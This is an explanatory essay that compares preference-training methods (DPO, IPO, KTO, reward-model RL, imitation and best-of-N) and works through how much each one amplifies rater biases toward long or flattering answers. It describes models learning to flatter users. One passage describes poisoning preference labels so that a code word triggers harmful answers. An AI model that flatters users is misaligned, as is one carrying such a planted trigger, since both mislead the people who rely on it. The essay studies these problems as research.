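# Whether contrastive preference objectives amplify rater bias more than imitating top-rated outputs

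## What are the training methods, and what counts as amplifying a rater's bias?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. The model can already answer questions, and developers adjust it further using judgements about which of its answers are better. These judgements come from raters, who may be paid people or other AI models. Usually, a rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks one, which is called the *chosen* answer. The other is the *rejected* answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made this kind of training famous, and since 2023 researchers have proposed several simpler methods that use the same data.

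Some of the mistakes raters make are systematic, such as favouring long or flattering answers. One worry is that contrastive methods, which push a model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, will amplify this bias, while methods that only imitate the best answers will just reproduce it. Whether this is true depends on how each method uses the raters' labels and on what counts as amplifying.

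### What each method does with one pair

Suppose a user asks how long to roast a chicken. One answer gives the time and temperature in two sentences. The other gives the same information and adds four paragraphs of padding. The rater, impressed by the effort, picks the longer one.

Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen answer (here the long one) and y⁻ for the rejected answer. The model gives every possible answer a probability, π(y|x). Developers also keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, the *reference model*, with probabilities π_ref(y|x). Most of the methods below work through one quantity, the log-ratio:

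s(y) = log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The value of s(y) is zero at the start of training, positive once the model is more likely than the reference model to give answer y, and negative once it is less likely. The average of s(y) over the trained model's own answers is the *KL divergence*, the standard measure of how far the model has moved from the reference model. If the share of long answers rose from 40% to 50% and nothing else changed, the KL divergence would be about 0.02.

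Several of the methods also share an assumption about raters, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the *Bradley–Terry model* every answer has a hidden score r(x,y), and the chance that a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is

σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that real raters break the assumption in at least two ways. They sometimes prefer A to B and B to C but C to A, and different raters want different things.

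**Reward-model RL** is the oldest of the methods and has two steps. Developers first train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score, by minimising −log σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ) over all the pairs. On the chicken pair this pushes the long answer's score up relative to the short one's. The pairs then play no further part. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

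average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here β sets how heavily the model is penalised for moving away from the reference model, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. The usual algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). It makes text that scored better than expected more likely and text that scored worse less likely, and it clips each update to limit how much the model changes in one step.

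**DPO** (direct preference optimisation) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the model that maximises the objective above and solved it for the score. The answer is that r(x,y) equals β·s(y) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model that extra term cancels, which leaves a loss on the language model itself:

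DPO loss = −log σ( β · [ s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) ] )

The term in square brackets, called the gap here, starts at zero, where the loss is 0.69. Each update pushes the long answer's log-probability up and the short answer's down with equal weight, and that weight is largest on pairs that the model currently ranks in the opposite order to the label. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.47 at a gap of 5 and 0.13 at a gap of 20. It never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers it further.

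That last property is what **IPO** (identity preference optimisation) changes. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the open-ended loss with a target:

IPO loss = ( [ s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) ] − 1/(2β) )²

With β at 0.1, the target gap is 5, and the loss penalizes overshooting it as much as undershooting it. At the target, the long answer is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely relative to the short one as it was under the reference model. The original paper uses τ instead of β; *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the version printed here. Raheja and Pochhi scale the loss differently, so their target is 1/β, which is twice as large. Comparing results at the same β across papers therefore requires checking which formula each one used.

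**KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses) breaks the pair up. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, mark the chosen answer "desirable" and the rejected one "undesirable" and give each its own loss:

for y⁺: λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β( s(y⁺) − z₀ ) ) ]

for y⁻: λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β( z₀ − s(y⁻) ) ) ]

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much the desirable and undesirable examples count, and both are 1 by default. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the KL divergence, made by matching prompts with other prompts' answers in the same small batch. Training treats it as a constant. KTO therefore compares the long answer and the short one each with the model's general drift, not directly with each other, so it also works on unpaired thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It still counts as a contrastive objective here because it makes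 undesirable answers less likely. Its way of splitting pairs is naive, as the KTO paper says, because an answer that lost narrowly is still labelled undesirable.

They also warn that settings that work well for DPO, including β, may not work well for KTO, and they say KTO's best learning rate is 2 to 10 times DPO's. Running both methods with identical settings therefore does not show that both were optimised equally hard.

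**Imitation** is the simplest of the lot. It is ordinary supervised training on good answers, with the loss

imitation loss = −log π(y⁺|x)

In practice, the main way to imitate top-rated outputs is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the steps: sample several answers to a prompt from the current model, have a person pick the best one, discard the rest, and fine-tune on what remains. Because picking by hand is slow, a reward model trained on human comparisons replaces the person. Meta's developers did this for *Llama 2* (2023), sampling K answers per prompt and fine-tuning on the one with the highest reward-model score. This was their only RLHF method for the first several versions. Later they also ran PPO on the fine-tuned model.

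### Where the contrast sits

The Llama 2 recipe ends in pure imitation, but a reward model trained by contrasting outputs selects what the model imitates. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reward model's training loss as a "contrastive loss". The formula supports this description, since it has the same shape as DPO's, with r in place of β·s. Both reward-model RL and automated rejection sampling therefore include a contrastive step earlier in the process, when the reward model is trained.

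| Method | Material for the last training step | What that step pushes down | Contrast before that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, IPO | Chosen and rejected answers, in pairs | The rejected answer | None |
| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | Answers marked bad | None |
| Imitation of rater-chosen answers | Chosen answers | Nothing directly | The rater's own choice |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a reward model | The model's top-scored answers | Nothing directly | Reward model trained on pairs |
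| Reward-model RL | The model's fresh answers, with scores | Answers that score below expectation | Reward model trained on pairs |

Imitation can lower the probability of the short answer only indirectly. Probabilities add up to one, so making some answers more likely makes others less likely, but the training signal does not single out the short answer as one to avoid.

Even the last training step doesn't separate the methods cleanly. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with a one-step version of PPO on chosen and rejected answers from a fixed dataset, using a dummy reward of +1 for chosen answers and −1 for rejected ones instead of a reward model. This did as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, the 30-billion-parameter Llama. Comparing "contrastive" and "imitation" methods therefore at best compares their final steps, and a fair comparison has to keep the rest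 of the pipeline the same.

### Three ways a label goes wrong

A *random flip* is a label reversed by chance, with a probability that doesn't depend on the answers. For example, a rater may occasionally hit the wrong button. *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines random flips as each recorded label having probability η of being the opposite of the true one. Flips move every preference towards 50%. If 80% of careful raters would prefer an answer and 10% of labels flip, 74% of the recorded labels will favour that answer, so it still wins but by a smaller margin.

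*Systematic bias* is a consistent lean towards a feature that does not make an answer better. In a Bradley–Terry model, the feature adds a bonus to an answer's score. For example, a length bonus of 0.85 points makes raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from harm labelling. It reviews all 91 conversations on which the majority of human raters and the majority of AI raters disagreed about a user's intent. The human raters kept flagging whatever looked harmful on the surface, such as a death threat with no identifiable target or political criticism of a public figure, without working through the written definitions. The judgement that the human raters were wrong is the researchers' own, but the lean is clear, and more labels from the same raters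 would not remove it.

A *poisoned label* is one that somebody sets deliberately to plant a behaviour or damage the model. For example, an attacker who supplies part of a dataset could mark the harmful answer as chosen whenever the prompt contains a certain code word, and label everything else honestly. This may barely change the averages, because the harm is limited to the few prompts that contain the code word. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that adversarial samples can jailbreak a model, or get past its safety training.

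The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to ask several and take the majority, which reduces random label flips but amplifies a bias the raters share. If five raters each have a 30% chance of flipping a clear-cut label, their majority is right 84% of the time. But if each picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, their majority picks the longer one 84% of the time, so the bias has grown before training begins.

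### How often raters disagree

Raters disagree a lot, and how much they disagree varies widely with the question. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters each judged 400 pairs of replies in dementia-care dialogues. Their Fleiss' κ was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters agree much less about persuasiveness. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people asked which of two arguments was more persuasive gave the same answer 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

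In an older study, Liang and colleagues found 57% to 76% agreement among people and AI models judging summaries of Reddit posts. They took this to mean that roughly 25% to 45% of labels are noise. That estimate seems too high because it treats one party to each disagreement as always right. If both parties mislabel independently at the same rate, an error rate of only 14% would produce 76% agreement, and 31% would produce 57%.

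Agreement rates can only reveal errors that raters do not share. In *TaP* (2025), different AI models labelling 300 pairs agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for human raters. The models may have been more accurate, but a shared bias toward long answers could produce the same agreement.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by comparing raters with themselves. They searched PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human ratings on safety-related and ordinary questions, for cases where one person had rated two items of similar meaning. They counted a rater as inconsistent when the two scores, out of 100, differed by at least 15 points, which happened in 19.9% of cases in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673). Some of the PluriHarms gaps may well be reasonable, because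 in four of its seven pairs of prompts one prompt was more harmful than the other. On the three pairs that differed only in wording, 29% of the paired scores were more than 15 points apart. One person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 for harm, and a reworded version at 0.

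The less consistent raters tended to give lower harm scores, so large datasets would not average out the inconsistency as they would random error. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored content about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Filtering out the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers could not predict who would be inconsistent from demographic, ideological and psychological traits, so a developer has no easy way to screen out such raters beforehand.

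There are reasons to be cautious about the 18.6% figure. The consistency test in PluriHarms uses only those seven pairs of prompts. Raters who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, which may partly explain the link between consistency and severity. The scores are also for single items, whereas most preference training uses choices between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model would improve without the inconsistent raters. Still, behaviour that looks like noise in each rater added up to a bias across the group, which makes it hard to sort label errors neatly into noise and bias.

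All of these rates come from research datasets. As of 2026, Lambert writes, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so the error rates in the data used to train well-known models are mostly guesswork.

### Bias shift and amplification

We can measure changes in bias by counting how often a biased feature, such as an answer running past 200 words, appears in the reference model's answers, the answers marked as chosen, and the trained model's answers. *Bias shift* is the change in that frequency from the reference model to the trained model. *Amplification* means that the trained model shows the feature more often than the chosen answers do.

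For example, suppose the reference model gives long answers 40% of the time, and raters compare pairs of its answers that are equally good. When only one answer is long, they pick it 70% of the time. Both answers are long in 16% of pairs and only one is long in 48%, so the chosen answer is long in 16% + 0.7 × 48%, or about 50%, of pairs. A trained model that gives long answers 50% of the time has a bias shift of 10 points and no amplification. One that gives them 65% of the time has a shift of 25 points and has amplified the bias by 15 points.

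Both measures work only if the feature doesn't make answers better. If long answers were often better, part of the shift toward them would reflect real improvement. Experiments in which researchers plant a meaningless feature are therefore easier to interpret than studies of length in ordinary data.

The measured shift also depends on the choice of reference model. When no suitable starting model exists, Rafailov and colleagues build one by imitating the chosen answers before running DPO. In the example, that would put the reference model at 50%, so a final rate of 65% would count as a shift of 15 points instead of 25, even though the raters and their lean are the same.

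One perfect round of imitation cannot amplify a bias under this definition. The average imitation loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as it occurs among the chosen answers, so the feature appears at the same rate as in those answers. Imperfect imitation can produce a higher or lower rate. If training stops early, the model stays somewhere between the reference model and the chosen answers. If the developers then set it to always give its single most likely answer, a model that would otherwise give long answers slightly more than half the time can end up giving only long answers.

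The definition does not cover how the chosen answers were selected. Lambert notes that drawing more answers per prompt improves the best one available only if the reward model can tell good from bad. Among equally good answers, a reward model that has learned the raters' length bonus scores the long ones higher every time, though the raters preferred them only 70% of the time. If 40% of answers are long and the reward model picks the best of four equally good ones, it will pick a long answer in 87% of cases (1 − 0.6⁴). A model that faithfully copies those picks also gives long answers 87% of the time. It has not amplified the bias in the answers it copied, but its share of long answers is 37 points higher than in the raters' own picks.

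## How far does each objective move the model when raters lean one way?

With unlimited data and enough training, most of these methods converge, and we can calculate where with a little algebra. For example, suppose half of the reference model's answers flatter the user, half are plain, and the two kinds are equally good. When raters compare one of each, their bias leads them to pick the flattering one 60% of the time.

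A quarter of the pairs contain two flattering answers, a quarter contain two plain ones and half are mixed. Raters choose the flattering answer in 60% of the mixed pairs, so 25% + 0.6 × 50% = 55% of the chosen answers are flattering. A model that imitates them faithfully also flatters 55% of the time, so any method that produces a higher rate has amplified the bias.

One round of imitating pair winners can at most double how often the model gives any answer, however strongly raters favor it. This is because imitation multiplies each answer's frequency by twice its average chance of winning, and that chance can't exceed 100%. A second round could double the frequency again.

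### DPO and reward-model RL

DPO has no such ceiling. Let g be the gap in log-ratios between a flattering answer and a plain one. In 60% of mixed pairs the label pushes g up, with a force proportional to 1 − σ(βg). In the other 40% the label pushes g down, with a force proportional to σ(βg). As g grows, the upward pushes weaken and the downward ones strengthen, until they cancel:

0.6 · [1 − σ(βg)] = 0.4 · σ(βg)

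The solution is σ(βg) = 0.6, or g = log(0.6/0.4)/β. The odds of a flattering answer start at 1 to 1 and end at 1.5^(1/β) to 1. With β at 1, the model flatters 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10, so the odds are about 58 to 1 and the model flatters 98.3% of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the general rule for two answers. If a share p of raters prefers answer y, the trained model's probability of giving y is proportional to

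π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

Their proof covers reward-model RL too. With enough data, the reward model's scores reproduce the raters' split, so flattering answers score log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405 points, higher. The model that maximises average score minus β times the KL divergence gives each answer with probability proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β), and substituting the scores gives the rule above. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that this distribution is optimal by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and that distribution, so the objective is largest when the two are the same. They also show that DPO and reward-model RL have the same optimum even when raters violate the Bradley–Terry model, as long as some finite set of scores fits the labels best.

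So DPO and reward-model RL reach the same policy, even though DPO trains directly on rejected answers and the last step of reward-model RL does not use them. In both, dividing by β is what magnifies the raters' lean.

In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 80% of raters prefer one answer and β is 0.1, so the trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which means exponents of 10 to 100. The rule extends to more than two answers if the Bradley–Terry model holds, with p as the share of people who like each answer best. They imagine a survey on reducing income inequality in which 55% favour a higher minimum wage and three other policies get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the reference model gives all four policies equal probability and β is 0.1, the trained model would choose the minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

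A slight rater bias shifts the model as far as a strong one only if β is smaller. If raters favour flattery 51% of the time, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the model's rate of flattery from 60% to 98%.

By the same formula, DPO produces 55% flattery when β is about 2, the same as imitation, and at any larger β it moves the model less than imitation does. A contrastive loss therefore doesn't have to amplify a 60% lean, but a β of 2 is twenty times the top of the usual range.

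### IPO when raters agree and when they don't

IPO moves the model less on the same labels because its squared loss is minimised at the average target. Its strength setting is written τ here to distinguish it from DPO's β. With τ at 0.1, the 60% of mixed pairs that favour flattery have a target gap of +5 and the other 40% have one of −5. The average is 1, so the odds of flattery become e to 1, a probability of 73%.

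*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents IPO as the reward-model RL objective with the reward replaced by an answer's chance of beating a random answer from the reference model. Flattering answers have a 55% chance and plain ones 45%. Dividing the difference of 0.1 by τ again gives a gap of 1.

A win probability cannot exceed 1, but a Bradley–Terry score can rise without limit. This difference matters most when raters are unanimous. If they pick the flattering answer in every mixed pair, the Bradley–Terry model can represent that 100% preference only with an infinite difference in scores. DPO's optimum is therefore 100% flattery whatever the value of β, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* describes the same problem as an unbounded implicit reward that can dominate the KL term.

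Under IPO, flattering answers now beat a random reference answer 75% of the time and plain ones 25%, so the model gives a flattering answer with probability σ(0.5/τ). That is 62% when τ is 1, and a larger τ keeps the model even closer to the reference. When τ is 0.1 it is 99.3%, hardly better than DPO. IPO's bounded score makes its regularisation work, but the resulting bias can still be large when τ is small.

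Small samples can make raters look unanimous when they aren't. If 80% of raters would prefer an answer, there is a 51% chance that three of them all pick it, and with one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed the effect with a toy problem of three possible answers, each compared once with each of the others. DPO put all its probability on the answer that won both its comparisons, at every regularisation strength τ they tried. IPO stayed near the reference model when τ was large. In another dataset, one answer never won, and DPO drove its probability to zero.

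Those toy models had a separate adjustable number for each answer, whereas a language model shares its parameters across prompts. If the model represents flattery as a feature, it learns the 60% lean from thousands of mixed pairs, and the calculation that predicts a smaller shift applies. The calculation for unanimous raters applies if the model instead memorises individual answers. Real training probably involves some of both.

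### KTO and contradictory labels

With its default settings, KTO has no balance point short of 100% flattery. DPO settles at a 60/40 split because the minority labels gain weight as the gap widens. In KTO, a label's weight depends on how far the answer's log-ratio is from the reference point z₀, and it is the same for "desirable" and "undesirable" labels, so the 60% outweigh the 40% throughout training. The weights shrink as the model moves, which slows it down. How far it goes in practice depends on β, the learning rate and when training stops.

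Ethayarajh and colleagues present this tendency to favour the majority as an advantage. They prove that when raters disagree about two answers, KTO's update makes the majority's choice more likely relative to the other, provided that desirable and undesirable examples are weighted equally. A model at DPO's optimum can still give the minority's choice more often if the reference model favoured that choice strongly enough. In the flattery example, this would require the reference model to flatter less than 1.7% of the time with β at 0.1, or less than 40% of the time with β at 1.

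Siding with the majority, like majority voting among raters, helps against random mistakes but makes a shared bias worse. The KTO paper acknowledges part of this problem in its impact statement, which says that the training data do not represent the wider population and that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

The paper also shows that an example's influence on training fades to zero as its log-ratio becomes extreme in either direction. This can keep KTO from fitting bad labels that flatly contradict what the model has learned, though it can also keep it from learning examples that are difficult but correct. It offers little protection against raters' shared taste for flattery, because every log-ratio is zero at the start of training and the biased labels therefore begin with their full influence.

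### Best-of-N

The calculation for best-of-N works like the earlier one for long answers. If the reward model has learned the raters' lean, it selects a plain answer only when all N answers are plain. With four answers, that happens 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of the time, so 93.75% of the selected answers flatter, and a model that copies them flatters at the same rate.

The selection uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model trained on a 51% lean would give the same 93.75% as one trained on unanimous raters, as long as it learned the lean at all. As N grows, the result approaches 100–0. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that a 51–49 split among raters also becomes 100–0 when a model maximises reward with no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

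*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this same case, two equally common answers with one scored higher, to correct a formula that many papers rely on. The formula gives the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model as log N − (N − 1)/N, but the paper proves that this is only an upper bound. In the flattery example, the true value is 0.46 for four answers, where the formula gives 0.64, and 0.69 for sixteen, where it gives 1.84. The divergence in this example cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, for any N. The formula is nearly exact when every possible answer is individually improbable, which is usually true of long answers.

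They also prove that best-of-N can win at most N/(N + 1) of comparisons with the reference model, or 80% for four answers. In the flattery example it wins 72%, counting ties as half. The judge here is the same reward model that selected the answers, and every answer is equally good, so a respectable win rate can come entirely from bias.

### The methods side by side

The table gives each method's resting point in the flattery example.

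| Method and setting | Flattery, 60% lean | Flattery, unanimous raters | KL divergence, 60% lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of chosen answers | 55% | 75% | 0.005 |
| DPO or reward-model RL, β = 1 | 60% | 100% | 0.02 |
| DPO or reward-model RL, β = 0.1 | 98.3% | 100% | 0.61 |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 52.5% | 62% | 0.001 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 73% | 99.3% | 0.11 |
| KTO, trained indefinitely | 100% | 100% | 0.69 |
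| Imitation of best-of-4 | 93.75% | 93.75% | 0.46 |

Imitation of chosen answers reaches at most 75% even when raters are unanimous, because a quarter of the pairs contain only plain answers. These figures are endpoints, and real training often stops before reaching them. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the distortion in reward-model RL but cannot remove it, because the training target is still biased.

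The rows in the table mostly reflect the settings of β, τ and N, which are not on one scale, so the table is not a ranking of methods. For slight leans, DPO moves the log-odds of flattery about four times as far as IPO does at the same numerical setting, so IPO with τ at 0.1 corresponds to DPO with β at about 0.4. An N of 4 has no natural equivalent on either scale.

Researchers often compare methods at equal KL divergence from the reference model to get around this problem, but here that comparison can't show which method amplifies bias more. When only flattery varies, the share of flattery determines the KL divergence, so two methods that both increase flattery and have the same KL divergence must be equally biased.

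### When the reference model leans too

The earlier examples assumed a reference model that flatters half the time. When the reference model has its own lean, the formula for DPO and reward-model RL multiplies that lean by the raters' lean. For example, if the reference model flatters 70% of the time and raters pick flattery in 60% of mixed pairs, then with β at 1 the odds of flattery are (0.7/0.3) × 1.5 = 3.5 to 1, so the trained model flatters 78% of the time. If the reference model flatters only 10% of the time, the trained model flatters 14% of the time.

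Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias because it persists even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. With β at 1, reward-model RL reproduces the raters' split only if the reference model gives the two answers equally often. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not fix this. In the extreme case, if the reference model never gives one of the answers, the trained model never gives it either, whatever raters want. They use the term *preference collapse* for cases where the model virtually disregards the minority's preference.

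IPO has a similar problem. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that its fixed target can be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking of two answers. With τ at 0.1, if the reference model is more than 148 times as likely to give the rejected answer as the chosen one, the rejected answer stays more likely even after IPO hits its target exactly.

Xiao and colleagues looked for such lopsided starting points in two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two answers and compared their probabilities under the reference model. One answer was usually far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. This is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it seems because, as they point out, the probability of an exact text falls roughly exponentially with its length. A long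 answer can therefore be vastly less probable than a short one even if the model gives long and short answers equally often. Bias depends on the total probability of all flattering answers, and we can learn little about that by comparing two individual texts.

### Matching the raters instead of magnifying them

Both groups trace the problem to the KL penalty, which rewards variety in the trained model's answers (their *entropy*) and penalises answers that the reference model would be unlikely to give (the *cross-entropy*). A single β weights both terms, so a small β leaves too little weight on variety. Removing the penalty altogether would make the problem worse, as the 51–49 example shows.

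Slocum and colleagues therefore propose *Soft Preference Learning*, which weights the two jobs separately:

average of r(x,y) + α · entropy − β · cross-entropy

Setting α equal to β recovers the ordinary objective. The optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α), so α alone controls how much the method amplifies the raters' lean. In the flattery example with β at 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers flattery from 98.3% to 88%, and raising α to 1 lowers it to 60%, the same as the raters' rate. A DPO-style loss has the same optimum, so the method doesn't require reinforcement learning.

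The tests of Soft Preference Learning used versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. In a chat experiment, it gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO sampled at a higher temperature, which is the usual way to get more varied text. This held for all nine combinations of measures. On hard grade-school maths problems, where the model had 128 attempts, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than standard DPO and 4% more than DPO at a higher temperature. Standard DPO did best on the easy and medium problems. DPO also made the model more overconfident on multiple-choice questions than it was before DPO training, and Soft Preference Learning reversed that.

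None of these experiments introduced a rater bias and measured how training changed it, so the prediction about flattery remains theoretical. Quality fell at large values of α, and performance was best between ordinary DPO and exact matching. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noisy labels may be part of the reason, because some overweighting of the majority works like a majority vote and filters out random mistakes. Raters in their chat dataset disagreed 37% of the time.

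Xiao and colleagues went further and removed the reference model from the penalty, leaving only the entropy term. In theory this reproduces the raters' split exactly, but it made OPT-1.3B write gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure of how unnatural text is, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. They fixed this by applying the new penalty only to answers to which the reference model gave a reasonably high probability. This version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

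Even perfect matching would leave the flattery example at 60%, above the 55% in the chosen answers. It would reproduce the raters' lean whether or not the lean was a mistake. It would also reproduce their good judgements without amplifying them, which a developer who wants better answers may not accept.

### Why equal quality gain is the fairer comparison

To see what each method gives up, suppose answers vary in quality as well as flattery. They can be good or poor and flattering or plain, and all four combinations are equally common. Raters prefer a good answer to a poor one 80% of the time when both are equally flattering, and a flattering answer to a plain one 60% of the time when both are equal in quality. The two effects add together in the Bradley–Terry scores.

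DPO and reward-model RL now strengthen both preferences together. With β at 0.5, 94% of the trained model's answers are good and 69% flatter. With β at 0.1, almost 100% are good and 98% flatter. Lowering β therefore raises the share of good answers by about 6 points and the share of flattering answers by 29. The share of good answers nears 100% first because the raters' preference for quality is stronger, and after that further optimisation mostly increases bias.

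Equal KL divergence is not a fair basis for comparison here either. The divergence is 0.13 whether a model raises the share of good answers from 50% to 75% without changing flattery or raises the share of flattering answers from 50% to 75% without changing quality. Beirami and colleagues give a related example with three possible answers, in which best-of-N and regularised RL had almost the same win rate at each KL divergence but could favour very different answers.

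A more useful comparison is how much flattery each method adds for the same improvement in quality. For imitation, the table below assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' scores exactly. For DPO and IPO, β or τ is set to give the same share of good answers.

| Imitation method | Good answers | Flattery, imitation | Flattery, DPO | Flattery, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying raters' choices | 65% | 54.1% | 54.5% | 54.2% |
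| Copying best-of-2 | 75% | 62.5% | 58.0% | 57.6% |
| Copying best-of-4 | 93.75% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 68.0% |

At the same quality, most of the large differences in the earlier table disappear. DPO, IPO and copying the raters' choices are almost equally biased, and copying best-of-N is the most biased. Best-of-N always picks a good flattering answer over a good plain one, however small its lead, while DPO accounts for the size of the lead. If the raters' lean were only 51%, DPO would flatter 52% of the time at the quality level in the last row, and best-of-4 would flatter 74% of the time.

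That disadvantage depends on quality having only two grades, which creates many ties that the raters' bonus for flattery then decides. If quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point on the raters' score scale, ties disappear and a small bonus for flattery decides far fewer selections. Best-of-4 and DPO then both produce flattering answers about 60% of the time at the same average quality. Real answers may fall anywhere between these cases, and flattery and quality may be correlated, which would change the figures for every method.

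A real experiment also needs a measure of quality that does not share the raters' bias. If the judge also favors flattery, some of the flattery will count as improvement, and the more biased method will look better.

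## What does training against rejected answers add?

The calculations so far are for a model that writes both answers in every pair and trains until it converges. In practice, developers stop training after a limited number of steps and often use answers from other models. Rejected answers can then change the direction the model moves in, as well as how far it moves.

### One training step

Gradient descent changes the model's parameters in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest. For the DPO loss, the step on one pair is proportional to

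β · w · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ], where w = 1 − σ( β · gap )

The gradient ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that raises the log-probability of answer y fastest. DPO moves along that direction for the chosen answer y⁺ and against it for the rejected one. It scales this step by a weight w, which starts at one half for every pair and shrinks as the gap between the two answers widens. The imitation step is ∇log π(y⁺|x).

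In the chicken example, both answers are in English, are polite and give the same roasting time. These shared features contribute about equally to both terms and largely cancel. The four paragraphs of padding appear in only one answer, so the update mostly affects padding.

A *log-linear model* makes this exact. It describes each answer by a list of features φ(y), such as its length or number of errors, and makes the answer's probability proportional to e^(θ·φ(y)), where θ holds one weight per feature. The steps become

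DPO: β · w · [ φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻) ]

imitation: φ(y⁺) − (the average of φ over the model's own answers)

DPO compares the chosen answer with the rejected one, while imitation compares it with what the model already does.

When the model wrote both answers, DPO's first step is, on average, imitation's first step multiplied by β. In the earlier flattery example, 55% of chosen answers and 45% of rejected answers flatter, and the model's own rate is 50%. Imitation starts from the 5-point difference between the chosen answers and the model's own rate. DPO starts from the 10-point difference between chosen and rejected answers, which w halves to 5 and β then scales. The same relationship holds for any model, because ∇log π averages to zero over a model's own answers. The methods differ later, when imitation stops at 55% and DPO continues until the conflicting labels balance.

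If other models wrote the answers, the two first steps can point in opposite directions.

### Where the lost probability goes

When training makes an answer less likely, the probability it loses goes to other answers. Suppose a toy model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and has a separate adjustable score for each. A training step against C raises the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so A's score rises twice as much as B's. This makes A more likely relative to B, even though no rater compared them.

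Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, called this push a "negative gradient" and used it to explain why training methods behave differently. A *mode-seeking* method quickly concentrates probability on a few high-scoring answers, while a *mode-covering* method spreads probability over all the high-scoring answers. The two methods correspond to the two directions of the KL divergence. The mode-seeking direction penalises a model for giving answers that the ideal model would rarely give, so the model can ignore some good answers with little penalty. The mode-covering direction penalises a model for missing answers that the ideal model would give.

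Reward-model RL is provably mode-seeking, while imitation on a fixed dataset is provably mode-covering. The result for contrastive methods is weaker. For suitably chosen pairs, a negative gradient separates chosen from rejected answers at least as fast as imitation does.

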